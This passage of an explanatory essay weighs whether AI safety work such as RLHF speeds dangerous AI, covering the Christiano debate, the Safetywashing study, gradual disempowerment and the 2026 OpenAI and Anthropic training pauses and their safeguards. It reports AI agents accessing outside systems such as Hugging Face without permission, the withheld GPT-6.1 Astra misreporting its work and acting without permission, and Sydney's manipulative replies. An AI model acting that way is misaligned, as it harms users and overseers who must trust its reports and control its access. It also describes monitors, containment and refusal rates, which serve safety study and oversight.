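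Christiano rejected most of the charge that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making language models more useful and profitable. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought that holding it back would leave people underestimating AI for longer, and that change would be faster and more abrupt once they realized what AI could do.

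In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, or 2–5% of a yearly total of $200–500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that share, and estimated that such an increase would bring forward general-purpose AI as capable as people by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought the added money would have three to five times as much effect, because more of it would go directly into building such systems. That alone would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten. The critic also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

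| Cause | Who estimated it | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT | The critic | 8–16 weeks |

These are guesses by two well-informed people, and Christiano called the first one wild. RLHF would account for only part of ChatGPT's effect. The critic attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, while Christiano gave more weight to the free and convenient chat interface, and to the public not having noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

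Two OpenAI models offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 to score well on a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was better, though only modestly. But both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison measures only what the reward model added. OpenAI may also have changed other things, including the training data.

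Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known as Sydney in early 2023, gave users hostile and sometimes manipulative answers. The critic relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, noting that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. A third person pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of how a chatbot handles users who try to make it misbehave, which matters a great deal to a large company with a reputation to protect. That is a good reason to doubt that the modest difference between OpenAI's two models settles the question.

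The two sides also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety, and that Anthropic, whose staff came partly from OpenAI, was the only other company focused on making AI more capable that had set up RLHF.

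If other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the work did little harm and little good. Christiano replied that developing it sooner had value because researchers could then move on to harder problems. But the harm also comes sooner, since a product that arrives earlier attracts investment earlier. He conceded that the follow-up methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. His team could have waited, which weakens the case that early RLHF brought a large safety benefit.

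Nielsen read the exchange and thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten superintelligence. But he said he was torn, because practical work on real systems is the easiest way to learn how to make them safe. A common reply to Nielsen is that companies in the United States and China will race ahead regardless, so abandoning alignment research would end the main organised effort to make the outcome good for people.

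### Safety scores that rise with capability

Companies can cite test scores as evidence that a safety method works. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether such scores measure safety or only how capable a model is. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's results into one capability score that captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. Then they ranked the models by that score and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

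| Test of how well answers match human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 80 conversations graded by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Tests of general capability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench resembled a capability test more than capability tests usually resemble each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that companies could raise such scores just by training larger models and then present the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing and recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with capability.

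Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two rankings have in common. That share is about 62% for MT-Bench but only 39% for Chatbot Arena, so more than half of the variation in users' votes came from something other than general ability.

Both tests measure how well a model satisfies people, so their results do not show whether RLHF reduces harmful answers. Finding out would require testing the same model before and after RLHF, but Ren and colleagues compared different models, most of which had already been through it. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for newer ones. The study does show that rising preference scores do not prove a company's products are getting safer.

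### Gradual disempowerment

Nielsen worries about dangerous knowledge becoming easy to obtain, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about the danger of relying on AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests largely because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and obey the law. If AI systems take over those roles, people lose influence even if no system rebels. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

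Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the process. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide quickly, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The harm could grow even while each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so they say that methods of aligning individual systems are "not sufficient".

Kulveit and colleagues do not say in their main text that safety fixes deepen reliance, but some of their arguments point that way. They argue that governments may find AI attractive because a successfully controlled system does not take bribes, build its own power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Better control would then give a government more reason to replace its officials, including those who might have refused a bad order. They also describe how a repair in one part of society can move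 the problem to another. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone from the profits, people would depend on the state instead of the labour market.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The training pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 show that progress can be interrupted, at least for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes remedies such as taxes on AI revenue and rules requiring human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the harder companies will try to get around them.

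### More answers, less harm in each

The strongest defence of RLHF is that it made chatbots less harmful. Nielsen accepts this, saying that users can still make ChatGPT and Claude do terrible things but have to work harder than they did with Tay. If many people were going to use chatbots anyway, training the chatbots to behave better helped everyone who used them.

The break-even test for a coal plant has a simple counterpart here. Suppose a safety method prevents a share c of the harm from each use of a chatbot, and multiplies the number of uses by g compared with what it would have been without the method. Total harm rises only if

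g × (1 − c) > 1

If a method prevents 90% of the harm from each use, it could cause use to grow tenfold before total harm rose. If it prevents half, use could only double. If it prevents none, any growth it causes adds to the harm.

The answer therefore depends on the kind of harm. RLHF plausibly prevents a large share of insults and crude dangerous advice. It does much less against a group that retrains an open model to remove the safeguards, and nothing directly against the loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. RLHF can thus reduce everyday harms while increasing others. The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which is reasonable for bad medical advice but not for a single catastrophe.

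g should include only growth that the method caused. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, but that figure includes people who would have used it even if it had been less polite. Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons for adoption that have little to do with safety: AI works continuously, and companies can copy it cheaply.

According to *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life in September 2025, up from 37% in 2021. This rise does not suggest that polite chatbots have reassured people about AI in general, though people might have been even more worried if chatbots had kept behaving like Tay. People can also rely on a technology that worries them.

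Alexander defended working with AI companies. He argued that if safety advocates shamed the companies most willing to listen, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead, and safety researchers would lose access to the newest models. Promoters of clean coal made a similar argument about coal use abroad.

### Telling the two explanations apart

An AI company could measure much of this itself by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a chatbot. Both would have the same interface and underlying model, but one would be trained with RLHF and the other only on example answers. If RLHF drives adoption, users of the version without it should leave sooner. If the interface and the underlying model matter more, both groups should stay about equally long. Counting harmful answers in each group would also give an estimate of c. Christiano notes that developers still train models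 without RLHF, so the test is feasible, though a company might not want to give users the worse version.

Such a trial would miss the effect on competitors, because ChatGPT changed the behaviour of Google and Microsoft as well as that of individual users. Internal records would be better evidence of that effect. If executives wrote that they were holding back a chatbot because of its behaviour, and released it once RLHF had fixed the problem, the safety work would clearly have contributed to the release. Similarly, an official's note that a rule was unnecessary because chatbots already refused dangerous requests would be evidence that the safety work affected regulation.

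Measuring reliance would take longer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Researchers could then see whether businesses hand over more decisions after a supplier improves safety or after it improves ability. Suppliers often improve both in the same release, and the correlations Ren and colleagues found suggest that many published safety scores would not separate gains in safety from gains in ability.

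## The AI training pauses of 2026 and the terms for resuming

A pause in training tests Nielsen's idea of market-supplied safety, because the company loses time while its rivals keep working. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 and made new safeguards the condition for resuming. Canada's coal rule similarly let an old plant keep running only if its owner fitted carbon capture, but a government set that condition, whereas the AI companies set their own.

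OpenAI's pauses came after AI agents it was training or testing accessed outside systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Early safety policies committed AI companies to stopping in some circumstances. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, describes commitments to halt development and deployment if a developer's safeguards could not manage the risks. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

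Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the aim was to avoid slower development. The underlying argument is that a company that stops alone falls behind without making the field much safer.

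In November, Anthropic's chief executive called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he also thinks that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A pledge that applies only to a company with a significant lead would therefore seldom apply.

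According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Owners of coal plants make a similar claim when they offer carbon capture in place of closure. Yet Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer.

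### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI's first pause was small. In July it suspended its employees' access to a model trained for long tasks, then restored limited access after adding tests, closer monitoring and more user control (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

The next pause affected training itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended.

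The new safeguards included monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Suspicious activity goes to more powerful automated investigators and then to staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The retrofit at Boundary Dam reduced the plant's output by a similar share. Like a coal plant's owner, an AI company could save money by switching its safeguard off, but another incident could cost it more.

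OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face incident alone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August the company had also said that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards at that level during development as well as before release.

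OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the new safety and security requirements were in place before the restart, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Neither post gives a score that the large run had to reach. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning about Astra, the company confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

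The formula used earlier for chatbots can be applied to some of the evidence for that judgement. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. Total harm from such requests would still rise if the number of requests times the extra damage each success could do grew more than 4.8-fold. Astra is much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting security flaws, so the extra damage could be large. Refusals were one of several protections, and OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

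OpenAI paused again on 20 September. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents test its containment, repaired the weaknesses they found, and barred the models in training from the internet.

| Pause | What stopped | Stated condition for resuming |
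|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Employees' use of a model built for long tasks | New tests, closer monitoring, more user control |
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Stronger isolation of research systems, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New security requirements, more evidence of alignment |
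| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of frontier models | Tested and repaired containment, no internet access |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Better protection of the model and better alignment |

In each case, the company that paused decides whether it has met the condition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is further from the product teams than the managers are, but it still belongs to the organisation that wants to release the models.

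### Did the safeguards prolong anything?

Neither AI training nor ChatGPT had a closing date that a fix could postpone, so we have to compare what the companies did with what they would have done if they had no new safeguards to install. OpenAI might have kept training paused, in which case the safeguards allowed it to resume. Or it might have resumed anyway with weaker protection, in which case the safeguards made that training less risky.

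Anthropic's February decision makes the second possibility more likely, at least for a company with close rivals. A company that withdrew a promise to pause because of competition would probably not have stopped for long just because it lacked a better monitoring system. On that view, the pauses provided some protection and prolonged little. But OpenAI says missing safeguards did keep its largest run on hold, which is evidence against this view.

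The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that safety tests can constrain developers. OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release the model, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had become less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and welcomes the decision.

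But the decision also fits market-supplied safety, since few customers would want an assistant that misreports its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI lost one release but continued the programme. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it hopes to train the shelved model's base further with reinforcement learning to create future GPT-6 models. A better test would be a model that customers wanted but that put only outsiders at risk. Astra came close to this, and OpenAI released it with restrictions.

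### Safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a more general condition for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and ideally for documentation that amounts to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people, and OpenAI applies it before deployment, during training.

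In August, OpenAI listed the protections it had added. With a safety case, it would have to argue from evidence that those protections, taken together, made a particular run safe enough. A run can still be dangerous when every protection on the list is in place, much as Boundary Dam had all its capture equipment and still missed its target.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Its first guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring. They recommend, for example, that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement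 learning and don't cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among its new processes and said a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. A nuclear operator has to make its safety case to a regulator that can refuse permission. OpenAI's reviewers can also refuse, and the GPT-6.1 decision suggests that they sometimes will, but they answer to the company. Britain's "capture-ready" guidance shows that documentation achieves little if nobody enforces the commitments in it.

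### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. The company will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

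Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research runs continue, making up for part of the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

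A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The six-week delay does not stop all progress. Even if it did, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, about 77% more than a full year did. Safety work also speeds up if AI helps with it, but METR's estimate does not cover that.

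Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It adds that the company had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors and gave its purpose as protecting the model's weights from theft. A company would protect its most valuable asset for commercial reasons anyway. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of two models ten days before the listing on 19 November.

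The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as the blog concedes, so the company probably did delay something. The filing predates the essay by a month, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors thought the delay cost nothing, because funds tracking a major share index also had to buy the stock that day.

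The delay is consistent with the February policy. thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear edge in the strongest models by late September, and a company with a lead risks less by waiting. It is still unknown whether Anthropic would also wait if it were in second place.

### Evaluators, laws and the White House accord

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment. Amodei sees this as a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pressures others to match it. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race for safer practice also speeds up the race to build superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example without being in the lead. He also reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it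 promised, partly because both have commercial secrets to protect.

Evaluators have still found things that the companies had reason to keep quiet. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed came from internal data and staff interviews. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report, but did not announce this until 23 October. The evaluators could inform the public but had no say in when training resumed.

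Official checks are even weaker. Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the Associated Press reported that it is voluntary. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI also acted voluntarily when it told the administration it would delay Astra.

The companies also separate what they do to comply with the law from what they do voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices match California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for the California law, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies can meet a legal duty with one document and run themselves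 by another. If the promises that matter most are voluntary, a company can withdraw them, as Anthropic did in February.

Amodei now wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. It would also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and let a regulator ban a dangerous model. According to Tech Trenches, he also wants every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait. Like Canada's coal rule, such a law would be binding, and it would apply to Anthropic's rivals too.

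On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared industry standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals meet similar standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

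These proposals count against the idea that safety fixes mainly serve to keep regulators away. The coal lobby used the promise of capture to argue for delaying limits, whereas both AI companies are asking for limits on themselves. Critics suspect that the companies risk little by asking while no such law is close to passing. A company's lobbying on a specific bill would be better evidence of its position than an essay.

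An earlier test will come in January, when Anthropic decides whether its security and alignment work is good enough to end its delay and begin pretraining. If it first gave an outside evaluator the planned start date and the standard it has to meet, others could tell whether it had met the standard or lowered it.
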